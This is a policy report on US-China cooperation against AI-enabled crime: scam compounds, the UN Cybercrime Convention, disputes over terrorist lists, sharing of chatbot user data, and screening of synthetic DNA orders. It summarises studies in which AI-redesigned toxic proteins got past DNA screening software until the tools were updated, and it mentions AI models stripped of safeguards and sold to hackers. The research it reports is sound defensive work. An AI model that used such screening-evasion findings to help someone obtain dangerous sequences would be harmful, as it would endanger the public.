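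The gangs probably did move towards foreign victims, but how much Beijing caused this is less clear. Americans are richer, and chatbots have made it easier to cheat them in English. The pandemic had already forced the gangs to replace Chinese workers with foreigners. The shift could also have happened without bad intentions in Beijing. If Chinese police and banks protect Chinese people well, criminals will look for easier victims, just as better American defences might send them after Canadians or Japanese.

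American officials disagree about how much to blame the Chinese government. Commission member Reva Price told Congress that the government was implicitly backing the gangs. FBI co-deputy director Andrew Bailey said in June 2026 that his agents had found no evidence that Chinese officials ran or directed compounds, according to Herald Globe's *"Chinese criminal enterprises" linked to "scam compounds throughout Southeast Asia and beyond"*. *Crime, Corruption, and Power* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, blames Chinese governance and enforcement but likewise does not allege a state conspiracy.

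Beijing does not seem to have answered the Commission directly. Two Chinese ministries did not immediately respond when Mathieson asked about the Commission's claims in March. In February 2025, according to Xinhua's *China to further crack down on online gambling, telecom fraud* (2025), a Foreign Ministry spokesman said joint action with Thailand aimed to protect "the safety of Chinese citizens overseas". In May 2026, however, the police ministry spoke of the rights of people in all countries when it announced a raid on gangs that, according to American prosecutors, had targeted Americans. This is the best evidence against the claim that Beijing ignores foreign victims.

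### The Dubai raid and what came after

In April 2026 Dubai police, working with the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security, raided nine scam centres and arrested 275 people. Thai police arrested one more. American prosecutors charged six people, two of whom were still at large. The IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026) calls the cooperation "unprecedented", but mentions the Chinese ministry only in its opening sentence and doesn't explain what the ministry did. It also thanks Meta for providing "critical information".

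The Record's *US, China partner on scam center takedown in Dubai* noted that the Justice Department had not explained the status of the people arrested in Dubai. Compounds often hold workers against their will, so some of those arrested may have been victims. The number of arrests is also uncertain. FBI director Kash Patel later wrote of 311, and Reuters reported 300, according to La Nación's *Director del FBI, sobre alianzas con China y Rusia*.

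Patel also says that, behind the scenes, Chinese officers visit the United States one month and FBI agents go to China the next, and that the two teams talk every day about fraud, drugs, fugitives and violent crimes against children. In July he met China's police minister in Beijing, where they agreed to cooperate more closely, according to The Straits Times' *China's top police chief and FBI director pledge closer law enforcement cooperation* (2026). Former FBI officials worry that Chinese visitors could use their access to government buildings and staff to spy.

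Cooperation on fraud has therefore gone slightly beyond promises. Xinhua reported that month that when the Chinese police ministry listed the results of its work with the United States for the year so far, the only fraud operation it named was the one in Dubai. In 环球时报's *前所未有”！涉及中国，FBI局长最新表态* (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University sees a real change from exchanging information to "limited joint operations", but says such work shrinks when Washington becomes more hostile to China.

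The United States and China could also work together more easily in Dubai than in Cambodia or Myanmar, where they compete for influence. Analysts cited in 聯合新聞網's *中美阿聯酋警方首次聯手打擊杜拜電信詐騙 逮276人搗毀9窩點* thought both sides were still cautious about sharing intelligence in Southeast Asia, and expected them to cooperate case by case. American officials have accused Beijing of using raids on compounds to extend its control over the region, and joining a raid might help Beijing do so.

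Americans have missed evidence from earlier Chinese raids because they were not there. Chinese officers confiscated at least 640 computers and phones from scammers in Laos in 2023, and took a large number home from Myanmar the following year. Jason Tower of USIP told the Commission that Beijing had been unwilling to share what it found on such devices. The devices probably hold the names of American victims as well as evidence against the gangs. A new UN convention on cybercrime has rules for requesting electronic evidence, but a government can still be reluctant to hand it over.

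Unilateral measures still cause disputes. On 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, American regulators voted to cut Chinese phone companies' direct access to US numbers in order to stop illegal robocalls. Beijing called the decision "malicious" and threatened countermeasures, according to AFP's *China slams 'malicious' US ban on telecom firms' phone number access*.

Washington and Beijing have not run a joint operation against the scam gangs in Southeast Asia that target both their populations, largely because each government can protect its own people without the other and may even push the gangs towards the other's citizens by doing so. For AI-enabled fraud, it may be easier to start cooperating through AI companies than through the police. When OpenAI bans a gang in Cambodia, it makes the gang's work harder whether the next victim is in Ohio or Sichuan, and nobody has to decide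 which country gets the suspect or the money.

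## The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime

American investigators have no dependable way to get evidence from the devices that Chinese police seized in scam compounds. The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime could give them one. The General Assembly, including the United States and China, adopted the treaty by consensus in December 2024, and countries began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. China signed on the first day, but the United States still hasn't.

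### The older treaty and the new one

The United States already belongs to another cybercrime treaty, the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention, which it ratified in 2006 (WIPO, *Contracting Parties/Signatories*). It later signed an extra protocol on electronic evidence (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States Signs Protocol to Strengthen International Law Enforcement Cooperation*). China is neither a party nor an observer to the Budapest Convention, and it consistently supported Russia's push for a new UN treaty, according to EU Cyber Direct. Western governments wanted more countries to join the existing convention instead, but they lost the 2019 vote on starting negotiations by 19, according to LeidenAsiaCentre's *Towards a UN Centric Cybercime Treaty* (2024).

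The UN convention largely follows the Budapest Convention's definitions, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. SC Media's *US absence from UN cybercrime treaty praised by groups over privacy abuse* reports a claim that the new treaty would replace the Budapest Convention. That looks wrong, because the new treaty does not change members' duties under other legal assistance treaties.

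According to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026), 96 countries had signed the UN treaty by 4 December 2026, but only three had ratified it. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. Verdragenbank's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, a Dutch government list, identifies the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, so neither China nor the United States had ratified it. As of December 2026, no cybercrime treaty binds both Washington and Beijing.

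In November 2024, Biden administration officials said the United States would stay in the consensus but would not ratify the convention until it saw other countries put human rights controls into practice, Nextgov's *US still backs UN cyber pact* (2024) reported. The Trump administration sent diplomats to the signing ceremony in Hanoi but did not sign. The State Department told The Record only that it "continues to review the treaty". Washington can sign until 31 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*, and countries can still join after that. Many of America's closest allies have signed despite doubts about human rights, including Britain, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of the European Union's members.

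### What members have to do

The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the European Union, 2025) requires each member to criminalize eleven kinds of conduct. Five concern attacks on computers: breaking in, intercepting private data, damaging data, seriously disrupting a system, and making or trading the tools for any of these. The other six are forgery, online theft or fraud, child sexual abuse material, grooming children, sharing intimate images without consent, and laundering the proceeds of these crimes. Terrorism appears in the preamble but not in the list.

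The rules on evidence cover far more than these eleven offences. Members must help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which means an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. A murder or a bomb plot discussed with a chatbot could qualify.

Companies often delete data before a foreign government can finish the paperwork to request it. A member can therefore ask another to preserve the data before formally requesting it, and each member must keep a contact point open day and night for such requests. Members must also, where appropriate, tell each other about the methods criminals use for the eleven offences. This resembles Chan's proposal to share patterns of behaviour, except that the duty falls on governments and doesn't cover attempts to make a weapon.

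Extradition is limited to the eleven offences, and the act must be a crime in both countries. A government can refuse to hand over its own citizen, but if citizenship is its only reason for refusing, it must send the case to its own prosecutors when asked. Countries that require a treaty before they extradite anyone may use this one, but don't have to.

### An extorted hospital

Suppose every country involved has ratified the treaty. A gang in a third country opens an account with a Chinese company that runs an AI model on servers in Shanghai. The gang uses the model to find a flaw in an American hospital's network and write a program that locks patient records. Surgeons postpone operations, and the gang demands a ransom in cryptocurrency.

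| What the gang does | Offence under the treaty |
|---|---|
| Writes the locking program | Misuse of devices, which covers producing programs for such attacks |
| Breaks into the network | Illegal access |
| Locks the records | Interference with data |
| Stops the hospital's systems from working | Interference with a system |
| Demands a ransom | None by that name; theft or fraud may apply if the hospital pays |
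| Hides the money | Laundering |

The treaty has no extortion offence, but that makes little difference here because the gang has committed several offences the treaty does cover. It would matter more if the gang had bought stolen records from someone else and only threatened to publish them. If extortion carried a sentence of four years or more, member states would still have to help each other with electronic evidence, but the treaty would not provide for extradition on that charge.

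The Chinese company has probably committed no offence. The rule on tools covers programs designed or adapted "primarily" for these crimes and supplied with criminal intent, and a general-purpose chatbot is not such a program. The rule might cover a model that someone had stripped of its safeguards and sold to hackers.

American investigators find traces of the company's service in the malicious program and call the Chinese contact point. China must then take steps to preserve the account's records for at least 60 days. If the records show that the gang's traffic passed through a provider in another country, China must quickly disclose enough to identify that provider.

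The Americans have to send a formal request to see the records. Chinese police can order the company to produce everything it has stored, because the company is on Chinese territory. The gang's prompts would show what it had planned, and its payment details and login addresses might show who its members are. The Americans could then ask the third country to seize computers and extradite suspects. Because the gang used servers in Shanghai, Chinese police might also open their own case and ask Washington for the hospital's logs.

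American authorities may also be able to go directly to the company. Members must give their authorities the power to order any service provider that offers its services in their territory to hand over subscriber information. If the Chinese company has customers in the United States, American authorities could therefore demand the account holder's name and payment details, but this rule doesn't cover the prompts. The treaty defines a service provider mainly as a business that lets people communicate, so the company could argue that a chatbot doesn't count. The treaty also gives American authorities no right to enforce the order in China.

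None of this would recover the prompts if the gang had run an open-weight model on its own computer.

Beijing would have several grounds for refusing the formal request:

- **No matching crime.** A government can decline if the act is not a crime under its own law. This would be hard to argue here, because China punishes hacking too.
- **Essential interests.** It can refuse if helping would probably harm its "sovereignty, security, ordre public or other essential interests" (*ordre public* roughly means public order).
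- **Domestic law.** It can refuse if its own law would forbid the same step in a similar Chinese case, or if the request conflicts with its legal system. Data protection law can also block the transfer of personal data.
- **Persecution.** It need not help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for, say, their religion or political opinions.

The second ground is the main concern. Beijing could say that the logs would reveal how a leading Chinese model works, and it would have more reason to invoke security if the gang also worked for an intelligence service. It would have to consult Washington before refusing and explain its decision, but Washington could do little about a bad explanation. According to Verdragenbank, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have opted out of the clause that lets members take disputes to the International Court of Justice, and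 China could do the same.

The treaty would also change formal requests between these two countries less than it seems to. Washington and Beijing signed a legal assistance agreement in 2000, and where two members already have one, its procedures and grounds for refusal apply unless both prefer the new ones. The treaty's rules on preservation would be more useful. A government that isn't ready to hand over a company's records may still be willing to stop the company from deleting them, which keeps the evidence available while diplomats negotiate.

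### The human rights objections

The convention defines serious crime by the length of the sentence, whatever the offence. If a government punishes insults to its president with five years in prison, it can ask other members for a critic's private messages as evidence of a serious crime, and ask them not to tell the critic.

*The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), a memo from the Washington think tank FDD, calls the treaty's idea of cybercrime overly broad and vague. It warns that Russia could use the treaty's duty of assistance to make Washington go along with Moscow's wishes or even help carry them out. A privacy critic quoted by SC Media was glad that the United States had stayed out, and feared that other countries could now compel companies to hand over data without American constitutional protections.

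The drafters responded with safeguards. Members must carry out the treaty in line with human rights law, and nothing in it permits suppressing free expression or other basic freedoms. Russia, India and 21 other countries supported an unsuccessful attempt to delete the clause on suppression, according to the Wikipedia article *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Police powers must be proportionate and, where appropriate, subject to review by a judge or another independent body. A government can also use the persecution ground to reject a request aimed at a dissident.

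These safeguards address FDD's fear about Washington fairly well, because the United States could refuse the request about the president's critic on at least two grounds. They protect a critic much less when the messages are stored in a country friendly to the government that wants them. The treaty allows that country to refuse but does not require it to, and each member's own law determines how much independent review there is.

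China and the United States took opposite sides on these clauses. In January 2024, China and other countries supported Iran's objection to explicit references to human rights, according to Global Initiative (2024). At the final round that August, China argued that human rights should not become an obstacle to cooperation, while the United States and others thought that leaving them out would itself be an obstacle, according to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*. The United States got many of the safeguards it wanted but still hasn't signed, which is unlikely to encourage Chinese diplomats to make similar concessions in talks on AI.

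### AI and the proposed protocol

None of the treaty's offences or rules on evidence mentions AI. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) point out in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that they can still cover crimes committed with AI because they are technologically neutral. The hospital case supports their point, since the gang would have committed the same offences if it had written the program by hand.

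The General Assembly has nevertheless told a UN committee to negotiate a protocol that could add offences. China and the United States each have a vice-chair on the committee, according to UNODC. In August 2026 China proposed offences involving terrorism, extortion, online gambling, prohibited goods and intellectual property. It also proposed criminalising the deliberate use of AI to spread false information. Under its proposal, companies that provide advertising, payment services or technical support could be liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using their services.

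Two of these ideas apply to the hospital case. Adding an offence of extortion would fill the gap in the treaty's list of offences. If "technical support" includes running an AI model, the company in Shanghai would have a strong reason to look for gangs among its customers, though it might do so by monitoring all of them.

China had already asked for an offence of spreading false information, without the reference to AI, during the negotiations on the main treaty, according to The Record's *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes 'dissemination of false information'*. Adding AI to the request does not make it easier for Washington to accept.

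Russia's draft goes further, covering the criminal use of AI, extremism, some statements about history, and any other deliberate unlawful act online that causes substantial harm. CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements* explains that countries define extremism and terrorism very differently, so including such offences could turn a treaty about hacking into one about speech.

Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* reports that Washington considers the talks premature because the main treaty is untested. Washington wants governments to decide whether they need a protocol before they discuss its contents. The European Union and Britain want evidence of a gap first. Norway would add an offence only where technology materially changes the nature, scale or impact of a crime and no other treaty covers it. AI might well meet Norway's first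 condition, since one person with a capable model could attack many hospitals at once, but each of those attacks is already illegal under the main treaty.

The UN will take up the question again in January 2027. Both governments could probably agree to outlaw a specific act like extortion, but China has put it in the same proposal as false information.

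## Who counts as a terrorist

If governments add an offence of terrorism to the cybercrime treaty, as China has proposed, they will have to agree on what terrorism means. In August 2026 Sun Lei, the chargé d'affaires at China's UN mission, warned the Security Council that terrorist groups were increasingly using AI. He wanted governments to keep new technologies from "the 'three forces' of violent terrorism, ethnic separatism and religious extremism", according to Xinhua's *China calls for effective governance of emerging technologies to fight terrorism* (2026). Washington does not object to keeping them from violent terrorists, but Americans may lawfully argue for a separate state or hold extreme religious views. If the two countries exchanged information about people who misuse AI, Beijing might expect information about separatists too.

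### The East Turkestan Islamic Movement

The longest-running dispute is over the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM), which has used violence to seek an independent state in Xinjiang, in north-western China. Most of its members are Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people from the region. After the attacks of September 2001, Washington wanted Chinese help against al-Qaeda, and Beijing wanted Washington to accept that China faced the same enemy. In August 2002 the American deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, announced on a visit to Beijing that the United States had listed ETIM as a terrorist group. The UN added ETIM to its own list on 11 September 2002, after China submitted the name, according to UN News' *Security Council adds 2 names to list of Al-Qaida and Taliban operatives*.

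The UN Security Council's summary *Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement* gives the UN's reasons for listing the group. It describes money and training from al-Qaeda, and blames the group's members for incidents in which 140 people died. It also refers to evidence of a plan to attack the American embassy in Kyrgyzstan, which would have given Washington its own reason to list the group. Much of the rest concerns arrests and seizures by Chinese police, which outsiders would have had trouble checking.

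By then the United States was holding 22 Uyghurs at Guantánamo Bay, and it let Chinese officials question them. The American military linked them to ETIM. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the government had not shown that one of them, Huzaifa Parhat, was an enemy combatant. The government had relied on unsourced claims about ETIM in intelligence reports, and the court said that repeating these claims did not make them true. Parhat argued that some of them came from Beijing.

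Beijing called the men terrorists and wanted them all back. Washington would not send them to China, where they might have faced torture, so it spent years looking for other countries to take them. The last three went to Slovakia at the end of 2013.

Each government came to think that the other had abused the cooperation. Beijing thought the Americans were sheltering its enemies. American officials suspected, with some reason, that China was using the campaign against al-Qaeda to pursue peaceful critics. In December 2003 China's police ministry put the East Turkestan Information Center on its own terrorist list. The group, based in Munich with an office in Washington, publishes reports on alleged abuses of Uyghurs.

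On 5 November 2020 the State Department removed ETIM from its Terrorist Exclusion List, which it uses to bar or deport foreigners. It said there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed. Yet in 2018 the American military had announced air strikes on ETIM training sites in Afghanistan. Confusion over names may partly explain the contradiction, since the fighters had long called themselves the Turkistan Islamic Party. A Latvian government copy of the UN list, FID's *Meklēšana sankciju sarakstos*, gives several similar names as aliases of ETIM.

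The decision also came while Washington was condemning China's treatment of Uyghurs. From 2017, the authorities in Xinjiang had sent hundreds of thousands of them to "reeducation camps", according to Alabama Public Radio's *The foreign fighters who helped topple Assad* (2026). Beijing accused Washington of a double standard on terrorism.

The UN finished a review of ETIM's entry 19 days after the American decision and left the group on its list. It still lists the group's leader, whose entry it amended in March 2025, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends Twelve Entries*.

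China does face a real danger from terrorism. In 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at Kunming railway station, and the Chinese authorities blamed separatists from Xinjiang. But Beijing has also used the word "terrorist" for people who write reports in Munich, which is a problem for anyone who wants to share information.

### Uyghur fighters in Syria

The dispute extended to Uyghur fighters in Syria after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Uyghurs had been among the rebels' best fighters, and the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, wanted to keep them. In June 2025 Trump's envoy to Syria, Thomas Barrack, approved a plan to bring about 3,500 foreign fighters, mostly Uyghurs, into the Syrian army. He thought they would be less dangerous inside the army than outside it. China abstained that November when the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Sharaa.

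The Syrian army's 84th Division now includes around 3,000 Uyghur soldiers, according to a Middle East Eye report reposted by Freedom Bunker as *Thousands Of Chinese Uyghur Jihadists ‘Put Down Roots’ In Syria* (2026). Their leaders say they have dissolved the movement's Syrian branch and cut ties with the leadership in Afghanistan. They would have reason to say so even if it were untrue, since their position in Syria depends on it, but Washington has been willing to give the arrangement a chance.

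Beijing still considers the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM) a terrorist organisation. On 16 November 2026 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, urged Syria to take "more determined and forceful measures" against listed groups including ETIM, according to Global Times' *China calls for progress on inclusive governance in Syria* (2026). Beijing may therefore regard some soldiers in the Syrian army, which Washington has agreed to work with, as members of a terrorist organisation.

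Chinese pressure also affects civilians. Intelligence Online's *Entre Pékin et Damas, un bras de fer feutré* (2026) reports that Beijing has quietly made investment in Syria conditional on limiting the rights of the roughly 20,000 Uyghurs living there. Syria in Transition's *The Uyghurs who went to war* cites an estimate of 3,000 to 4,000 fighters, so most of the people affected would be fighters' relatives and other civilians.

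China's representative at the UN said in November that groups such as ETIM were using AI and drones to improve their methods, according to the Bulgarian site Pogled.info. The reported remarks give no example, so an American AI company could not tell from them what activity to look for, and could perhaps only look for users who are Uyghur.

### Disagreements that run the other way

Beijing has protected alleged terrorists as well. The UN committee that lists associates of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State decides by consensus, so any member can put a name on hold. Hindustan Times' *US blocks China and Pakistan's bid to have UNSC designate BLA* notes that China did this when India and the United States tried to list several militants based in Pakistan, China's close partner. The best known is Masood Azhar, the founder of Jaish-e-Mohammed. The UN had listed his group in 2001, but China held up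 his listing for years and relented only in May 2019, after the group claimed a bombing that killed 40 Indian police.

The Baloch Liberation Army (BLA) is a stranger case because the two governments agree that it is a terrorist group. It fights for the independence of Balochistan, in Pakistan, and has killed Chinese citizens there. The United States has listed it as a terrorist group and condemned its attacks of January 2026, which killed at least 36 civilians and 22 security personnel, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges UNSC to sanction BLA after Balochistan attacks* (2026). But in June 2026 the United States, Britain and France blocked a request by China and Pakistan for the UN to list it. They argued that this sanctions list was designed for al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and their affiliates, not regional groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China renews UNSC push to sanction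 BLA, Majeed Brigade* (2026). China tried again in November and asked members to put aside "political considerations", a complaint that Indian diplomats used to make about China.

Washington has meanwhile widened its own use of the word "terrorist". In February 2025 it listed eight Latin American criminal groups, including the Sinaloa cartel, as foreign terrorist organisations. These groups kill many people, but mostly for money, whereas terrorism usually implies a political aim. A Chinese chemical broker who knowingly supplies one of them can now face an American charge of supporting terrorism, for conduct that Chinese police would handle as a drug offence.

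| Group or person | Washington | Beijing | UN terrorist list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | Terrorist | Terrorist | On it |
| ETIM | Off the exclusion list since 2020 | Terrorist | On it since 2002 |
| Masood Azhar | Terrorist | Held up his UN listing until 2019 | On it since 2019 |
| BLA | Terrorist | Wants the UN to list it | Not on it |
| Sinaloa cartel | Terrorist since 2025 | Handles its suppliers as drug criminals | Not on it |

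The Islamic State is an easy case for Washington and Beijing to agree on. Its Afghan branch claimed an attack on a restaurant in Kabul on 19 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability* (2026). The restaurant was Chinese, and seven people died. DawatMedia24's *Terrorist Threat in Afghanistan Must Be Taken Seriously, China Tells UNSC* reports that the American and Chinese envoys both named the branch as a continuing threat at a Security Council meeting the next month.

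### Two legal definitions

American criminal law defines terrorism by the act and its apparent purpose. The act must be a crime that is violent or dangerous to human life, and it must appear intended to intimidate civilians, coerce a government, or affect a government's conduct by mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping.

China's Counterterrorism Law, in force since 2016, defines terrorism as 主张和行为 (advocacy and acts) that use means such as violence, destruction or intimidation for political, ideological or other ends. The ends are much the same as in American law. The important difference is that the Chinese definition includes advocacy, so a view counts as terrorism if the authorities think it supports such methods. The law also prohibits possessing items that promote terrorism and forcing others to wear clothing that promotes it. It requires action against "extremism", which it calls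 the ideological basis of terrorism. Extremism includes inciting hatred by distorting religious teachings, so officials have to decide which teachings are distorted.

Xinjiang's 2017 regional rules show how broadly a government can define extremism. The signs they list include face-covering veils, "abnormal" beards and a refusal to watch state television, none of which involves violence or a plan for it.

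American law also covers more than violence. Once Washington lists a foreign group, helping it is a crime even if the help is peaceful. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld this rule against Americans who wanted to teach a listed Kurdish group how to petition the UN. But the Court left people free to praise such a group or to campaign independently for the same cause. The American rule therefore allows a Uyghur to post an essay in favour of independence, which would put them in serious danger under the Chinese rule.

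### What an American company could be asked to hand over

The first version of Chan's proposal on threat-actor information included the "possible individuals or groups involved" in attempts at misuse. In a May 2026 interview with Hass, he spoke only of "categories of threat actors" (Hass and Chan). The later wording is much safer, although Beijing would probably use "East Turkestan forces" as a category.

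If a Chinese agency asked about a user, an American AI company would have a lot of information to give. It may hold the user's name, email address, payment details and login locations, as well as everything they have typed or uploaded. People tell chatbots about their health, families and politics, so a few months of prompts can reveal more than a list of phone calls.

The case of the Chinese journalist Shi Tao is a well-known precedent. In 2004 he used a Yahoo account to send an overseas website the Communist Party's instructions on covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo's business in China gave the police information about the account, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Yahoo said it had to obey Chinese law, but later apologised to his family. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in China, so Beijing has less power over them than it had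 over Yahoo, but a sharing agreement could give it a channel it now lacks.

Removing names from shared prompts would give only limited protection. A Uyghur student in Istanbul might ask an American chatbot to translate her brother's account of his detention, and then ask how to send it without anyone tracing it. A filter meant to detect terrorists trying to avoid detection could flag the conversation. The American company might then delete her name and send the prompts to a Chinese company as an example of suspicious behaviour. The text would still contain the brother's home town and the date of his arrest, which would be enough for the police in Xinjiang to find the family.

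The Chinese company could not promise to keep the text from the police, because the Counterterrorism Law requires internet companies to give them technical access and help with decryption when they investigate terrorism. A warning from one company to another may also not get the review that a formal request between governments would.

Even a good-faith search for dangerous people mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose that ten of a company's ten million users are trying to make a pathogen, and that its filter catches nine of them and wrongly flags one innocent user in 100,000. The filter would flag about 100 innocent people, such as novelists, students and worried biologists, and they would make up more than 90% of the list. An employee could clear most of them by reading their conversations, but the company would have to do this before it sent the list abroad.

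China would also have reason to hesitate. Since September 2025, American forces have killed people on boats that the US government says were carrying drugs for terrorist groups. A Chinese company that reported a customer's suspected link to a cartel could not be sure that the customer would be tried rather than killed.

### Limiting the exchange to acts, or to listed groups

Supporters can reply that stopping someone from culturing a virus doesn't require a definition of terrorism. The examples in Qi's reply to Chan include pathogen design and attacks on hospital networks, and anyone who asks for help with these is dangerous regardless of their politics.

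The Security Council gives this approach some support, since its members evidently find it easier to agree on methods of attack than on which groups to name. In September 2026 it adopted its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over mentioning specific groups, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The members agreed to express concern about terrorists' use of new technologies. Xinhua's account, *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026), mentions the internet and drones but no particular group. On the same day, Sun named ETIM alongside the Islamic State and complained of other countries' "double standards", as Xinhua's *China calls for solidarity, cooperation to fight terrorism* (2026) reports.

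Hacking would be the hard case for a rule about acts, as it would be for common safeguards, because a dissident evading censorship and a gang hiding its servers may ask a chatbot similar questions. The rule could also be abused if, for example, Beijing named an activist and claimed that he had asked a Chinese chatbot about poisons. One safeguard would be to let companies search only for dangerous requests, never for a person. A Chinese company could then ask whether other companies had seen a suspicious set of questions, but not what a particular Uyghur in Istanbul had been typing.

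Limiting the exchange to groups on the UN list would revive the old dispute over who counts as a terrorist, even though it looks simpler. The list includes the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM), so Beijing could ask about its alleged members from the first day. It omits the cartels and the Balochistan Liberation Army (BLA), which both governments call terrorist. Someone who plans an attack alone may not belong to any group, and it is often hard to establish whether a person is a member of one, as it was for Parhat.

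A shorter list of groups that both governments consider terrorist would be better, and might begin with the Islamic State and al-Qaeda. The sender should still have to show what the person did, because otherwise an official could describe a dissident as a supporter of the Islamic State.

But a complete ban on sharing names could keep police from stopping an attack. Suppose a man in Shanghai disguises his location to use an American company's chatbot, asks how to grow a dangerous bacterium, and describes equipment he has already bought. The company notices, but only the Chinese police can reach him in time. An American official who has read the conversation and thinks the danger is real and close would be right to tell them where to look, even without any assurance of a fair trial. The student's conversation mentions no such preparations, so under the same test it would never leave the United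 States.

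## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening is a check by a company that makes DNA to order on what each customer has ordered and who the customer is. The company can refuse a dangerous request without deciding who counts as a terrorist.

Screening DNA orders can prevent AI misuse because a person who uses AI to design a toxin has only a string of letters until someone makes the matching DNA. Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz call this step a "key choke point" in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. A DNA company can catch the order whichever model helped design the sequence, including an open-weight model on the customer's own laptop. Zheng, replying to Chan, wants the two governments to limit terrorists' access to "enabling inputs" as well as to AI, and custom DNA is an obvious candidate.

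The danger predates today's AI. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which prompted private companies to begin work on preventing misuse, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). But screening covers only one route to a weapon. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that people can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch, as reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Screening also does not address hacking, fraud or ordinary bombs.

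### From an order to a refusal

The customer uploads a file containing the sequence, the order of the chemical letters (nucleotides) in the DNA. The company's software looks for the closest match in a large database. If that match is a "sequence of concern", usually one from a known dangerous pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order, as *Beyond sequence similarity* explains. The software can check for matches to both the DNA and the protein it would produce.

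A flagged order may come from a legitimate customer. Vaccine developers, for instance, often need part of the virus they are trying to stop. The company therefore checks the customer's identity, institution and stated purpose. An employee who understands the biology can ask for more information, and the company then fills the order or refuses it. It may also report it to the authorities.

Many flags are false alarms because a dangerous bacterium has many genes for ordinary tasks, which its harmless relatives may share. The American rules of 2024 exempted sequences that also occur in an unregulated organism. Without an exemption like this, reviewers would spend much of their time on harmless orders and might become careless about the rest.

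An order split into pieces that look harmless separately is harder to catch. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have developed a program that considers all the pieces in an order together and estimates how hard it would be to join them into a known toxin sequence. In their test data, it identified every disguised sequence without a false alarm, according to Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*. But it can't examine pieces the customer bought elsewhere. Companies would have to compare orders to catch those, and they would be reluctant to show competitors what their customers are working on.

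Benchtop machines let buyers make DNA in their own laboratories without ordering it from a synthesis company. The manufacturer can check who buys a machine, but the machine also has to check each sequence before making it. Gronvall worries about the many machines already in use, because new American rules encourage but do not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones.

### The test with AI-designed proteins

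*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, October 2025) tested whether AI could defeat the screening software. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used open-source AI programs to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants on a computer. They then submitted the corresponding DNA sequences to four screening tools.

The screening tools could not reliably detect the redesigned proteins, and thousands got through. The researchers then worked with the tools' developers on an update, after which the tools caught, on average, about 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work like the originals.

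The remaining 3% may not be working toxins, because the researchers relied on computer predictions to judge which variants were likely to work, and nobody made the dangerous proteins to test them. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University told the Science Media Centre, in its *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, that getting from an AI design to a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Some of the designs may be impossible to make. He still thought the risk was serious, because screening software mainly checks for resemblance to known threats.

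In a July 2026 follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested whether the tools could detect orders split into short fragments. They cut 5,505 sequences, most of them AI redesigns, into about 700,000 overlapping fragments. Two of the four updated tools remained effective on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The group also tested 1,036 harmless designs to check for false alarms, and one of the original tools raised many.

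These results are reassuring about today's design programs, but the follow-up used only redesigns that at least three of the four tools had already flagged at full length. It therefore measures how well the tools detect fragments of designs they can recognise, not what share of all dangerous designs they would stop. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, which gave the project access to real tools but also gives those companies an interest in the result.

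Wittmann and colleagues do not expect the present screening method to last. If AI can one day design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones, software that looks for resemblance will miss them. They want tools that predict what a sequence does, or that use information about the customer and other orders, but say none is ready for routine use. The United States and China would therefore have to keep updating any common standard.

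### American rules

Washington has relied on research funding to get DNA orders screened. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy DNA only from companies that follow its screening rules, but privately funded laboratories could buy from any company.

On 5 May 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. He also asked for proposals to Congress within 180 days to extend screening beyond federally funded buyers, according to ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025).

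The replacement was 15 months late, which created a problem for companies. Under the old framework, they were to begin looking on 13 October 2026 for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that, less than two weeks before the deadline, the government still had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this.

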